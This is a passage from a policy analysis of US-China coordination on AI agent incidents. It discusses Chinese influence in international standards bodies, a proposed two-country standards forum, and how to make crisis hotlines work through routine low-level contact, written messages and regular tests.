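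#### Chinese influence on standards

The 2024 brief expected American suspicion of China in standards bodies to be the main barrier. It cites a 2023 Carnegie Endowment article, according to which the Chinese government has tried to manipulate international organisations. China has also used the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas investment programme, to promote standards that suit it. A two-country forum would ease part of this worry because China could not outvote the United States with the help of countries that depend on its loans, and either side could refuse a text it disliked.

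Other countries may resent rules that the United States and China write without them, and an agent can attack Australia or Brazil as easily as China. The United States and China could send their text to SC 42 after trying it, as the brief suggests for standards that the allied group writes. The suspicion would then return, but delegates would at least be arguing about a procedure that the two countries had already used.

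#### Hotlines that nobody answers

A hotline helps only if the other side answers. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. The two countries also agreed in 2015 to set up a hotline for cooperation against cybercrime, but there is little public evidence that it ever settled a serious dispute.

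China's refusal in 2023 was probably a political choice, and better equipment would not have changed it. Leaders may use silence to show anger. An incident channel is more likely to work if calls are routine and handled well below ministerial level, because a duty officer who confirms receipt of a list of server addresses has not made a concession. Written messages also help because the recipient can read them and start checking its own systems without agreeing to talk.

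Regular tests would reveal a broken hotline before anyone needed it. Operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline, set up in 1963, have traditionally exchanged test messages every hour. The United States and China could start with one test a day and publish the share of tests that each side answers on time.
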